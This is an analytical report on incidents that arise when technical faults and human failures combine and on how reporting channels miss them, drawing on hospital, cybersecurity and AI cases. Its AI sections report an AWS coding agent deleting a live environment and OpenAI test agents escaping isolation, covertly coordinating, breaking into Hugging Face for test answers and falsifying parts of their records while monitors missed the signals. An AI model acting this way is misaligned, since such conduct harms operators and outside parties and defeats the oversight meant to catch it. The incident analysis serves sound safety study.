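The records inside Meta were unusually close together. The forum thread contained the question, the agent's answer, a footer warning that the answer came from a bot, and the employee's reply. According to Meta's spokesperson, the reply showed that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. The company's incident record listed the severity and presumably the data involved. Someone at Meta must have connected the two records, but the company hasn't described how. The public learned of the event from The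 Information, a news site, and then from The Verge.

Two archives outside Meta describe the event differently. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which rests on a single press report, the agent posts bad advice and an employee follows it. The other entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, comes from an automated monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In its AI-generated summary, the agent gives inaccurate advice and acts without approval, and this exposes the data. The summary omits the employee who followed the advice, so a researcher who searched the OECD archive for failures of human checking would probably miss the case.

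The AI Incident Database also lists similar incidents, which software picks by comparing their wording. For the Meta case, it lists three about self-driving cars. This one example suggests that other cases with the same structure would be hard to find from the text alone.

### The Amazon Web Services interruption, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account that four people familiar with the event gave the Financial Times. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need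 a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The company says that a role, meaning a set of permissions, was wrongly configured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

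The company also stressed how small the event was. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

The two sides also disagree about a second event. Several employees said that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in another outage, and one senior employee called the outages small "but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false, but made a narrower claim to the Financial Times, that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. An internal outage would be consistent with the narrower claim and the employees' account, but hard to reconcile with the broader denial.

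The two accounts of the December event, at least, match on most of the facts. Neither side denies that Kiro made the change or that its permissions were too broad. If the employees' account is right, the technical fault was that the agent chose a destructive method for a job that presumably had a safer one. The domain failure was the access rule and the missing approval.

AWS wrote an internal review, which the Financial Times said covered an outage of cost management features. The permission system would have shown the role, and Kiro's history would have shown the commands if the engineers kept it. No reports came through the customer channel.

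Amazon cites the lack of inquiries as evidence that the event mattered little. That is reasonable but limited evidence, since few people check their cloud spending hourly and some customers may have waited for the page to come back. An organisation that relied on complaints to find failures would have no record of this one. AWS deserves some credit for having a procedure to review errors whatever their effect on customers, and for later requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. But the public knows about the agent's part only because employees talked to a newspaper.

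### "User error" or "AI error"

Meta and Amazon answered their critics similarly. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, as a human could have done, and that the engineer could have avoided the trouble by knowing better or checking. Amazon said that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption. Both statements may well be true, but they show only that the human or access failure was a cause, which doesn't rule out the AI as another.

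To test whether each failure mattered, we can remove one at a time. With narrower permissions, Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment. With the same broad permissions but a less drastic plan, nothing would have gone wrong that day. At Meta, either a correct answer or a careful reader would have prevented the harm. In Rothman's model, a causal pie is a set of causes that together produce an outcome. The companies have pointed to a different pie, in which a human makes the mistake instead of the AI, but the AI's mistake is still part of the original one.

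Amazon's argument would be much stronger with numbers. If engineers with such permissions delete live systems about as often as Kiro does, replacing Kiro with a person would prevent few deletions, and it makes sense to fix the access rules instead. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that could be either because they aren't or because nobody had counted. A useful count would compare changes by agents with similar changes by engineers, including the many that went well.

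The Decoder thinks the new safeguards conflict somewhat with Amazon's explanation, because the company introduced them only after the incidents. This argument isn't very convincing, since a company could be expected to add peer review after an ordinary human mistake too. The employees' claim about approvals is more damaging. If people normally needed a second approval for such changes and the agent's work went through without one, the access failure came partly from the way AWS had introduced its agents. In that case "any developer tool" is too broad, because a change made by hand would have needed an approval that Kiro's did not.

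Both sides have reasons to prefer their own label. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. The employees were anonymous, and the senior one was clearly unhappy with how Amazon used AI. But where a form allows only one cause, either label could leave half of the problem unfixed, as with the missed tumour. It would be better to record that an agent deleted a live system using permissions broader than anyone intended, and that no second person had to approve the deletion.

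### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Two companies investigated the last and largest case, each from its own side. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with many copies working in parallel as agents. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments without internet access, but they could install software from a shared package service. They learned to use that service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

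The technical faults included unknown security flaws in the package service, other flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing systems, and models that pursued their goal far outside the task. There were as many human and organisational failures. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. At Hugging Face, a provisioning error had given one shared account administrator rights over several internal computer clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

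The more interesting failures concern what people did with the warnings. The dates below come mainly from the companies' own reports.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed something | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered |
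| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in the hacking test scanning the network and using a message board | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A break-in at the package service, which had crashed the night before | They closed the known routes and rebuilt the service; testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin | It cut off the intruder and published an account on 16 July |
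| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's public account | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | They traced it to the hacking test and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | They recognised a single incident |

On 27 June, an alert about network scanning led responders to the test, and they found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. They had no reason to think this was dangerous, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Eight days later the same activity resurfaced as an outage, and the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or what it implied.

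The July responders treated the event as a security problem. They revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the service's maker about the flaw. These steps were sensible but dealt with only one cause. The models still tended to look for ways around their limits, and on 8 July agents found another route to the internet and built another message board. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding may require specialists from several teams.

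Hugging Face saw the intrusion from its own side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses language models to sort security signals. No single signal was conclusive, but the correlation between them revealed the attack. Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem for security chiefs, explains at SANS, a training organisation, that each early probe was too weak to reach the threshold for escalation. In its later timeline, Hugging Face says it had to correlate thousands of faint events across several systems while the agent kept trying new paths.

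Secondary accounts disagree about what went wrong next. According to noze, nothing correlated the signals during the attack. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's reading of the same timeline, reports that the software combined the signals correctly but didn't raise the alert's priority, so it never paged the staff on call. Anzenna's version fits Hugging Face's own words better. Hugging Face also said that serious signals now page a responder within minutes, the fix one would expect if the alert had existed and gone unread. A reader who trusted noze might buy software to correlate signals when the real need was for serious alerts to page someone.

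After containing the attack, Hugging Face still didn't know who was behind it. Its 16 July account left open which language model the attacker had used. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask about its own data. The two companies were discussing the break-in three days before either established that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI finally began investigating on 19 July, after an alert that agents had attacked its own systems. The company says these attacks played no part in the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. While following up the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had stolen them, and its own investigation had found the same account and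 an address belonging to OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights OpenAI's account, in a talk, of asking for the credentials to be revoked and learning that they already had been.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face break-in by itself. The later report shows that the proof came from comparing the two sets of evidence. Investigators also had to allow for misleading evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of some of their own records, although OpenAI reports that the logs its graders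 and monitors ultimately saw were unaffected.

The match depended on luck as well as skill, because both companies happened to hold the same strings of characters, and no one could mistake that overlap for a coincidence. If the agents had left no stored credentials behind, OpenAI would have known only of an internal security incident and Hugging Face only of an attack by an unknown party, and the link might have taken much longer to find.

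### Hindsight and the choice of cases

One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. These five show that a technical fault and a human failure can together cause harm in real organisations, including rich ones with good engineers. They also show how the harm came about in each case, which statistics rarely do. Nobody could have learned from an error rate that the nurse's scanner was checking tablets against the wrong order, or that responders had found the message board and decided the test could go on.

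Even the path calls for some caution, because investigators already know the outcome, which makes the warnings that pointed to it easier to notice than the many that led nowhere. The State Department's staff look perceptive because their alert was real, but the same rule had raised false alarms before, which a team could have ignored without harm. Levitt's doubt about the dose is memorable for the same reason. Nurses must often wonder about odd orders that turn out to be correct, but those doubts don't get recorded in books.

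OpenAI's two accounts of August 2026, published on the same day, describe the early signals differently. The technical report says some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have", which admits a mistake. Choosing between these judgements would require knowing how many similar alerts the responders handled that month and how many came to nothing.

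OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible and would be a real improvement. But in its retrospective reviews, OpenAI had tuned its monitor to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes that tuning, catching the same incident is an easy test. The claim also leaves out how often the system would raise false alarms, which matters a great deal to the staff on call.

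The five cases can't show how often joint failures happen, because each was chosen for involving one. Each also became public only after something unusual happened. A senior doctor wrote a book about his own hospital, a government board investigated the theft of a cabinet member's emails, employees of two companies spoke to journalists, and a break-in at one company forced another to explain itself. The AI Incident Database is selective in a similar way, since an ordinary entry requires a report already published elsewhere.

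If investigators are more likely to connect the records when the harm is serious, published cases will make joint failures look rarer and, on average, more harmful than they are. Suppose 1,000 joint failures happen in a year, and 990 do minor harm while 10 do serious harm. If investigators connect the records in 1% of the minor cases and half of the serious ones, they will publish about 10 minor cases and 5 serious ones. A third of the published cases would then be serious, compared with 1% of all joint failures that year.

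The five cases are also biased because somebody connected the parts in all of them. Joint failures that nobody connected can't appear in a collection like this, however large it grows, because they look like a late diagnosis, a brief outage or an odd entry in a log. So the cases can't show how often people fail to connect the parts, or who usually connects them. To find that out, researchers have to start from a group of patients or events picked without regard to fame, look for the harm themselves, and then check which channels had recorded it.

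## Comparisons of channels: how little they overlap

Several groups of researchers have compared reporting channels in hospitals. Trained reviewers read a sample of patients' files for adverse events, a method called record review, and the researchers then look for the same events in the hospital's other channels. The overlap, meaning the share of one channel's events that also appear in another, is very small in most of these comparisons.

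### Eighteen events out of 498

In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) used 5,375 files from 14 Dutch hospitals on patients who went home or died in 2004. Nurses screened the files for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Two doctors then read each flagged file independently. The reviewers found 498 adverse events.

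The hospital could also have learned of those events through a staff incident report, an informal complaint, a formal complaint to a committee, or a claim for compensation. The researchers searched these four systems for reports about the same patients, then compared dates and descriptions to see whether a report concerned the same event. They also counted reports of something that had led to the adverse event. Even so, the four systems together contained reports for only 18 of the 498 events, or 3.6%.

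Staff had reported 10 of the 18 events and patients or their relatives 9, with one event in both a staff report and a complaint. (One sentence in the paper credits patients with 14 events, but the paper's other figures add up only with 9.) About 3% of the 353 staff reports about patients in the sample matched an adverse event that the reviewers found, compared with 16% of the 69 complaints and claims from patients. The researchers suggest that staff reports matched less often because nurses write most of them, probably about nursing, while adverse events often concern treatment by doctors. Many doctors don't think of a surgical complication as a reportable incident. They discuss complications at separate meetings, which the study had to leave out because some hospitals kept only handwritten notes of them.

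The two groups also noticed different kinds of event. Events reported by staff averaged 4.6 on a six-point scale of preventability, while those reported by patients averaged 2.4. The events patients reported also seemed to have more serious consequences, but there were so few events that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The sample wasn't typical of hospital patients, because the researchers deliberately included many who had died. They also missed complaints that arrived after 2004. Even if late complaints had doubled the number of events patients reported, the four systems would still have held only about 5% of the total.

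Other hospitals had similar results. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 960 files from a Swedish hospital and found 271 adverse events. The hospital's voluntary reporting system contained 17 of them (6.3%). *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review that put this share at about 4%.

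The Swedish hospital received 24,834 reports over the four years of the study, during which it had 128,100 comparable admissions. If adverse events were as common among all those patients as in the sample, there were about 36,000, or three for every two reports. Yet the reports covered only 6% of the adverse events in the sample. Many reports presumably concerned near misses and risks, which the system also accepts.

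American figures are higher, partly because they count more channels. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that incident reports captured 14% of harmful events among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*). In 2025 it reported that hospitals had captured about half of such events (*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*). This doesn't show that reporting improved, because the second figure also counts hospitals' other surveillance systems.

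According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, inspectors asked hospitals about 266 harm events that an earlier review had found. The hospitals had no record of 49% of the events, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had recorded another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm. Encouraging staff to speak up wouldn't fix this, because it depends as much on how they define harm as on their willingness to report it.

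HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* counts 94 patient harm events that hospitals had captured. The rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five.

Severe harm makes a report more likely, but many severe cases still go unreported. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a study of 113 Swedish malpractice claims for death or serious injury. Medical officers had reported only 20% of these cases to the national health board. More recently, Van Dael and colleagues compared complaints and staff reports in London and found 446 events that appeared in both. Staff reports of these events were 5.8 times as likely as other staff reports to be classed as serious incidents. But only 7.6% of the 5,265 complaints and 0.6% of the 81,077 staff reports described a shared event. The researchers didn't review patients'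 files, so they couldn't count the events that both channels missed.

### What each channel notices

Hogan, Olsen and colleagues (2008), in *What can we learn about patient safety from information sources*, compared seven sources at one hospital in southern England over a year. They counted incidents that could have harmed a patient as well as those that did. For six of the sources, they searched the whole year's records of adult medical and surgical patients. For the seventh, case notes, they reviewed only 220 admissions because reading files takes much longer.

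| Source | Incidents | In no other source | Most common type | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports of clinical incidents | 484 | 428 | Medication errors (21%) | None in 67% |
| Administrative codes for complications | 462 | 399 | Treatment and procedures (57%) | Mostly impossible to grade |
| Health and safety reports | 221 | 197 | Patient accidents (96%) | None in 57% |
| Complaints | 176 | 148 | Communication and consent (22%) | None in 61% |
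| Inquests | 21 | 10 | Treatment and procedures (52%) | Death in all |
| Claims | 10 | 7 | Treatment and procedures (40%) | Low in 60% |
| Case notes (220 admissions) | 71 | 61 | Treatment and procedures (23%) | Low or moderate in 75% |

Staff reported two infections all year, while the administrative codes, which clerks enter after a patient leaves, showed 181. A manager who read only the staff reports would have thought infections were hardly a problem. Similarly, the staff reports of clinical incidents included 15 patient accidents, while the health and safety database included 212.

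If the 220 admissions were representative, case notes for the whole year would have contained about 8,800 incidents (margin of error about 6,500 to 12,100). The 484 staff reports would be 4 to 7% of that, close to the Swedish result. The true overlap may be lower than the table suggests, because the researchers matched records by patients' names, and two records with the same name could describe different incidents.

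An American team compared five channels at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety*, sorted the incidents from each into a common set of categories. A summary by CRICO, a malpractice insurer, describes what stood out:

- Staff incident reports often concerned identification, especially mislabelled specimens.
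- Patient complaints often concerned poor communication.
- Malpractice claims also featured communication, and had the most errors of clinical judgement.
- Walk rounds, in which executives visit the wards to ask about safety, tended to bring up equipment and supplies.

The summary lists no speciality for the fifth channel, the hospital's risk management department. The claims covered 1996 to 2006 and the other data only 22 months, so the five channels could not all have recorded the same events. The Boston study is therefore weaker evidence that channels miss each other's events than that they record different kinds of problem.

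This distinction matters for the English figures too. A database of falls and a set of codes for infections would hardly overlap even if each were complete, because they record different events. Low overlap between two channels therefore doesn't prove that either is missing events it is meant to record. The comparisons with record review are stronger evidence, because reviewers were looking for harm of every kind and most of what they found was in no other channel.

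Record review also misses things. In the Dutch sample, 332 patients had a report that matched no adverse event in their files. Many of those reports probably concerned rudeness, delays or near misses, but some may have described real injuries that the reviewers overlooked. Reviewers also depend on what staff wrote down. The file of the patient with the missed tumour would contain the late diagnosis and perhaps the original scan, but it would not mention the dozens of false alarms the radiologist had dismissed that evening.

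### Estimating what both lists missed

The overlap between two lists can also help to estimate how many events neither list contains. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a pond, tags them and puts them back. A week later she catches 50 fish and finds that 10 have tags. If 10 out of 50 fish are tagged, then the 100 tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the pond holds about 500. In general:

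estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

For hospital events, a staff report serves as the tag and a patient's complaint as the second catch. The calculation can be made from the figures of Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues, though they didn't make it themselves. Staff reported 10 adverse events, patients reported 9, and one was on both lists. The estimated total is therefore 10 × 9 ÷ 1 = 90, but the reviewers found 498.

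The estimate of 90 is extremely fragile because it depends on a single shared event. With two shared events it would have been 45, and with none the formula would have required dividing by zero. The gap between 90 and 498 could also be partly due to chance. If there were 498 events and the two groups reported independently, they would share at least one event about 17% of the time.

The estimate is also probably too low. The method assumes that every event has the same chance of getting onto a given list and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Suppose 1,000 adverse events happen but only 200 are noticeable to anyone at the time. Staff report half of these, and patients independently report half. Each list then has 100 events, with 50 in common, so the formula gives 200. That is the correct number of noticeable events, but it leaves out the other 800, and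 longer lists wouldn't help.

The missed tumour would have been among the 800 for its first five months. An estimate of the number of joint failures based on the overlap between complaints and staff reports would probably leave out many cases like it.

A report in one channel can also prompt one in another. In London, patients' concerns prompted 123 of the 446 staff reports about shared events. Without those reports, the overlap would fall to 323, and a capture-recapture estimate would rise by more than a third.

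The opposite error happens when two channels look for different things. Applying the formula to pairs of sources in the English hospital gives wildly different totals for the same year:

| Pair of sources | Sizes of the lists | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports and inquests | 484 and 21 | 9 | 1,100 |
| Health and safety reports and complaints | 221 and 176 | 10 | 3,900 |
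| Staff reports and administrative codes | 484 and 462 | 35 | 6,400 |
| Staff reports and complaints | 484 and 176 | 4 | 21,300 |

The estimate from the case notes was about 8,800. The first estimate is far too low, probably because a death is likely to lead to both an inquest and a staff report. The last is far too high if the case notes are right, perhaps because patients complain about communication while staff report drug errors and broken equipment. With only four shared names, chance could also explain much of the excess. The pair with the most shared names gives the closest estimate, but without the case notes nobody would have known which estimate to believe.

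So capture-recapture is a poor substitute for record review here. Three or more channels would improve it by letting statisticians model some of the dependence between lists, but adding lists can't account for events that none of the channels can detect.

### Lists of attackers

Hospitals might be a special case, since busy people write most of the reports. In cybersecurity, by comparison, machines do much of the recording. Companies and volunteers publish or sell threat-intelligence feeds, which list signs of an attack, called indicators, such as the internet addresses attackers use or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Customers use these indicators to block attacks or to search their own networks for intruders.

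Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of internet addresses for nearly eight months and grouped them by type of threat. Among addresses used to scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses used to guess passwords and over 97% for each of the other four types. An earlier dataset from 2016 showed a similar pattern.

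For scanning, the researchers also had something like a record review: a network telescope, which is a block of about 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them in a few minutes is almost certainly scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed only 1.7% of them. The feeds listed a larger share of the busiest scanners, but still only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses.

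An indicator that appears in only one feed might be a valuable discovery or a mistake. Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so Li and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate and could only count entries that were almost certainly wrong or unusable. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that no internet traffic could have reached at the time, and in 13 feeds such addresses made up more than 1% of the entries. In one spam feed they made up 79%, though its provider may have included them on purpose. Twenty-one feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites. A company that automatically blocked every address on one of these feeds would have cut its programmers off from GitHub, where many programmers keep their code.

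These counts give only a minimum number of false alarms. But an entry that appears in only one feed isn't necessarily false. One feed of malicious files shared barely 1% of its entries with any other feed, yet at least one antivirus program had flagged 99.9% of the feed's entries.

Paying more doesn't seem to solve the problem. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services, accessed through an author's internship at a customer. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5 to 4.0% of the indicators for a group came from both, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, though this is based on only a few dozen cases. Less than 1% of either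 vendor's indicators appeared in any of four free feeds.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but false alarms mattered a lot to the 14 customers interviewed for it. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat, so they liked small, selective feeds. A manager at a security company described phoning clients at two in the morning about critical alerts that turned out to be false, which he said happened very often. Combining more feeds would make this worse. If ten feeds of equal size have no entries in common and 1% of each is wrong, the combined list is still only 1% wrong, but it contains ten times as many false alarms as a single feed.

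If two feeds share only 4% of their entries, a customer who buys the second one gets mostly new information. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) wrongly cites the 2.5 to 4.0% figure as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage. Overlap doesn't measure whether the new information is useful.

Later work found more overlap in some cases. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands* (2022), studied a large community that shared lists of malicious web domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. One plausible reason is that established channels are slower to detect a new kind of threat.

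Timing also affects how useful a second channel is. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of attacks in social media posts. The system found 1,126 indicators that also appeared in six public feeds, and it found 18.7% of them first. A count of overlap would treat all 1,126 as duplicates, but a few days' warning can be enough to block an attack.

### Who notices when an AI service fails

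Comparable evidence on AI systems is scarce. The most relevant study is the one Sidhu and colleagues cite for the share of incident reports that come from people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. It uses the company's incident database, which records whether an automated monitor or a person, such as an engineer or a customer, detected each problem.

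| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Reports were almost three times as likely to come from people when the service involved generative AI. False alarms don't explain the difference. If the false-alarm rates apply to the same reports, people reported about 39% of the genuine incidents in AI services and 14% in other services.

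Some of the gap probably reflects how new the services were. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different ones for every 100 incidents they reported, compared with 74 for other services. The data end in early 2024, and Microsoft may well have better monitors now.

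But some failures are hard for ordinary monitors to detect at any stage. Of the serious incidents the researchers examined in detail, 14.5% were what they call invalid inference, in which the model runs normally but returns a bad answer. Users often find and report these. Ordinary monitors track measures such as response times and failed requests, and a wrong answer can arrive on time without an error message, as it did with the missed tumour.

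Despite their advantage, human reports of AI incidents took longer to resolve than monitor reports, and engineers had to pass a larger share of them to another team (14.3% compared with 9.3%). A monitor's alert usually identifies the service that failed and may link to instructions, while a customer may know only that the answers have become strange.

Unlike the hospital studies, this one doesn't measure overlap. The database records only one source for each incident, so it can't show how often a customer and a monitor detected the same problem. It also leaves out incidents that neither detected. The 38.3% is therefore a share of known incidents, and the true share of failures that monitors miss could be higher.

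### Different events, or halves of the same one

Low overlap shows that channels record different events, but it doesn't show that the events a channel misses are joint failures, and many probably aren't. In the Swedish hospital, 120 of the 271 adverse events were infections patients caught during care, most often in surgical wounds or the urinary tract, and these can easily happen without any fault in the technology. Likewise, attackers' addresses on two different feeds may be unrelated.

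The English hospital's figures are more suggestive, because they fit what one would expect if the technical half of a joint failure were recorded in one channel and the injury in another. Staff reported 73 problems with medical equipment, in a database where two-thirds of all incidents had caused no harm. Only 1 of the 71 incidents in the case notes concerned equipment, and most of those 71 had caused at least some harm.

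But one would also expect this if equipment usually failed harmlessly and most injuries had other causes. Only three patients were named in both sources, which is unsurprising because the reviewers read the notes of fewer than 1% of admissions. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to check whether the equipment used in the injured patients' care had been working properly.

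## What report archives say about cause

Many incident reports record a cause as well as an injury, so researchers have read large collections of them to see how often the technology failed and how often its users did. The results depend heavily on who wrote the reports and how many causes the researchers allowed for each event.

### Ten harmful events out of eighteen

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning. The reports reached MAUDE, the FDA's device database, between January 2015 and October 2021. Of the 266 events, 248 were classified as problems with the device and 18 (7%) as problems with how somebody used it. Harm was involved in 10 of the 18 use problems and 33 of the 248 device problems, so a use problem was about 4.2 times as likely to involve harm.

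These figures could mean that users' mistakes are rarer than device faults but more dangerous, or they could result from the reporting rules. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports. As Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, US rules require manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time. A user who makes a harmless mistake has much less reason to tell the manufacturer. If another 57 harmless use problems happened but went unreported, 10 of 75 use problems would have involved harm, the same 13% as for device problems.

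"Device problem" is also a misleading label. One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, and most of its problems were mechanical, such as parts that moved without a command. Only 25 events were mainly due to an algorithm's error. The reports also end in 2021, before hospitals began using language models, so the analysis provides little evidence about the AI systems they are introducing now.

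The researchers gave each event a single category, based on the root cause named in the report or the factor that seemed most important, which is a bigger limitation for studying joint failures. In one case, a radiotherapy planner working from home on a small laptop moved a patient's target area by clicking the wrong function. A reviewer later approved the plan without noticing, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The researchers classed this as a use problem. But the screen design, the planner's slip and the reviewer's approval all seem to have contributed, and the published totals can't show that.

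Five other use problems involved people who were having a heart attack while a consumer heart monitor told them their rhythm was normal. At least one delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer blamed the users, because the device detects irregular rhythms and isn't meant to detect heart attacks. The readings may have been correct. It is harsh to call it a "use problem" when someone takes "normal" to mean that nothing is wrong, even though these cases don't involve a technical fault in the strict sense.

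### Two accounts of the same incidents

The reported cause of an incident can depend on who describes it. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) covers 37 incidents involving health software from 2019 to 2021. Hospital staff had described each incident, and the software's manufacturer had then investigated and written a conclusion. The researchers noted whether each account pointed to a human cause, a technical cause or both.

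| Cause | Staff's description | Manufacturer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Technical only | 28 | 23 |
| Human only | 8 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Too little information | 1 | 4 |

The totals look fairly stable, but the cause changed in 15 of the 32 incidents for which both accounts gave one. The paper describes the 15 as over two-thirds of the incidents, which its own table contradicts. Eight went from technical to human, six from human to technical, and one from human to both. None of the seven incidents that the staff's descriptions had attributed to people alone kept that label. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so an annual summary could look reliable while almost half of the entries behind it were in dispute.

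In six incidents, the manufacturers took the blame rather than shifting it onto staff. Jabin and colleagues think the main problem was that staff didn't understand how the software worked. In one incident, staff thought somebody had sent out a patient summary containing another patient's information, but the software had mixed up its message threads.

The choice of account affects which kind of cause looks more harmful. Going by the staff's descriptions, harm occurred in 9 of the 28 technical incidents (32%) and 2 of the 8 human ones (25%). Going by the manufacturers' conclusions, it occurred in 8 of 23 technical incidents (35%) and 5 of 9 human ones (56%). These numbers are far too small to support a conclusion, but the manufacturers' version matches the American finding that use problems are more harmful, and manufacturers also wrote most of the American reports.

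Only one incident was finally recorded with two causes, a person's entry error and incorrect system settings. Neither account gave enough detail to classify the consequences, so the collection contains no confirmed joint failures. Joint failures may have been that rare, or the manufacturers may have stopped looking once they had found an adequate explanation. If staff and manufacturers were each right about the cause they named, all 15 of the changed incidents had both a human and a technical cause. The mixed-up messages show that staff were sometimes wrong, so 15 is only an upper limit, though it is far above the one incident recorded with two causes.

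The forms are part of the difficulty. Jabin and colleagues cite earlier research on Swedish reporting systems that made staff file a second incident to choose a second category. Staff under time pressure were unlikely to do that. If a nurse did, one joint failure would enter the statistics as two incidents with one cause each.

### More reports, same gaps

Later studies of MAUDE cover more reports. Babic and colleagues examined 943 from 2010 to 2023, linked to a list of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and submitters filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions.

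Those labels often didn't match the events described in the reports. Both reports marked as deaths concerned people who had used the glucose monitor, but one death was unrelated to the device, and nothing suggested that the device was involved in the other. Some of the monitor's "malfunctions" were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. Babic and colleagues conclude that many events recorded as algorithm malfunctions were errors by technicians or analysts. They also point out that the database doesn't track how human factors and the device relate.

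One example from Babic and colleagues is less clear-cut than they suggest. In January 2019 a patient tested negative for heart disease on a HeartFlow analysis. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. The report classified this as an injury. HeartFlow then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake, and Babic and colleagues argue that "injury" was therefore inaccurate.

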